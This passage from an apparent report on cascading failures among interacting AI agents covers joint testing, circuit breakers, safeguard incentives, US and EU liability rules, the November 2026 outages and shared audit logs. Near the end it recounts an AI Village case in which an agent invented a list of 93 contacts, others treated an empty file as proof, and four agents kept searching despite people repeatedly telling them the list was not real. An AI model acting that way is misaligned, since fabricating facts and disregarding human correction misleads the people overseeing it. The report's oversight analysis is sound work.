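When a cascade spreads across companies, each company may notice only a small local fault. A shared platform can require members to report incidents and test their agents together. Without such a platform, a company can test its agents against imitations of other companies' agents, but the results are only as accurate as its guesses about how the real ones behave.

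Stopping a cascade on the open internet would require many operators to act together. Reid and colleagues see stock market circuit breakers as a model, but no organization has brought operators together to agree on a circuit breaker for agents. It is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who halted a shared service to stop a cascade. Halting only part of a system can make matters worse, as happened in the 2010 flash crash, when some firms stopped buying shares while others kept selling.

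### Why companies may spend too little on prevention

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a cascade from 10 to 5 percent. A cascade would cost the company $10 million and everyone else $90 million. The safeguard saves society an average of $5 million a year but saves the company only $0.5 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

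Making the company pay for all the damage would change this, but only if investigators can trace the damage to it. If they succeed 30 percent of the time, the company's expected saving is 5 percent of $37 million, or $1.85 million, still less than the safeguard costs. A company that could not afford to pay for all the damage would also have too little reason to prevent it.

If a rule requires the safeguard, no one has to trace each failure afterwards. The 2026 framework makes a related argument that limits on shared resources have to bind every member, because companies that hold back lose out to competitors that do not. But a fixed rule may require the wrong safeguard, especially while tests of whole systems remain unreliable.

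### Legal duties in late 2026

The US Congress has not passed any of the major bills on advanced AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), lawmakers had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

European Union law covers parts of the problem. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents. These duties apply to the developer of a model rather than jointly to the companies whose agents interact. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their computer systems and report major incidents, and the most important firms must run realistic attack exercises at least every three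 years.

EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which treat software as a product. A court can presume a causal link if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove. This could help the victims of a cascade, but the rules protect individuals and do not cover a company's lost revenue.

### The outages of November 2026

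Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

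Such a cluster can occur by chance. If large outages happened independently and once a week on average, about one year in six would have a calendar week with five or more. The real rate is unknown, so this calculation shows only that a cluster is weak evidence of a common cause.

There may still be an indirect connection, because organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage. If hasty repairs had also caused others, the outages would have been a common-cause failure without an attacker. But the director was explaining only the NSA's outage, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

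### Records that would help

Investigators would have to compare records from several organisations to tell a cascade from failures with a common cause. In a cascade, each failure should follow a message, a command or a change in load from the system that failed before it. If the failures had a common cause, the records should show the same update or input reaching several systems beforehand. However, if the organisations' clocks differ by two seconds, investigators cannot reliably order events one second apart.

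The 2026 framework recommends recording each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results under a unique identifier that names a responsible owner. When several organisations are involved, each would sign its part of a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature shows that an organisation vouches for a record, but the record could still be false. A shared log would also gather confidential information in one place, making it a target for attackers.

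Records of who created a file, and on what evidence, would have helped in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies work together. In 2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

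Most failures that companies contain internally never become public, so outsiders learn mainly from the dramatic ones. Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to identify a culprit, because a cascade can result from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who will answer for each part of a system.
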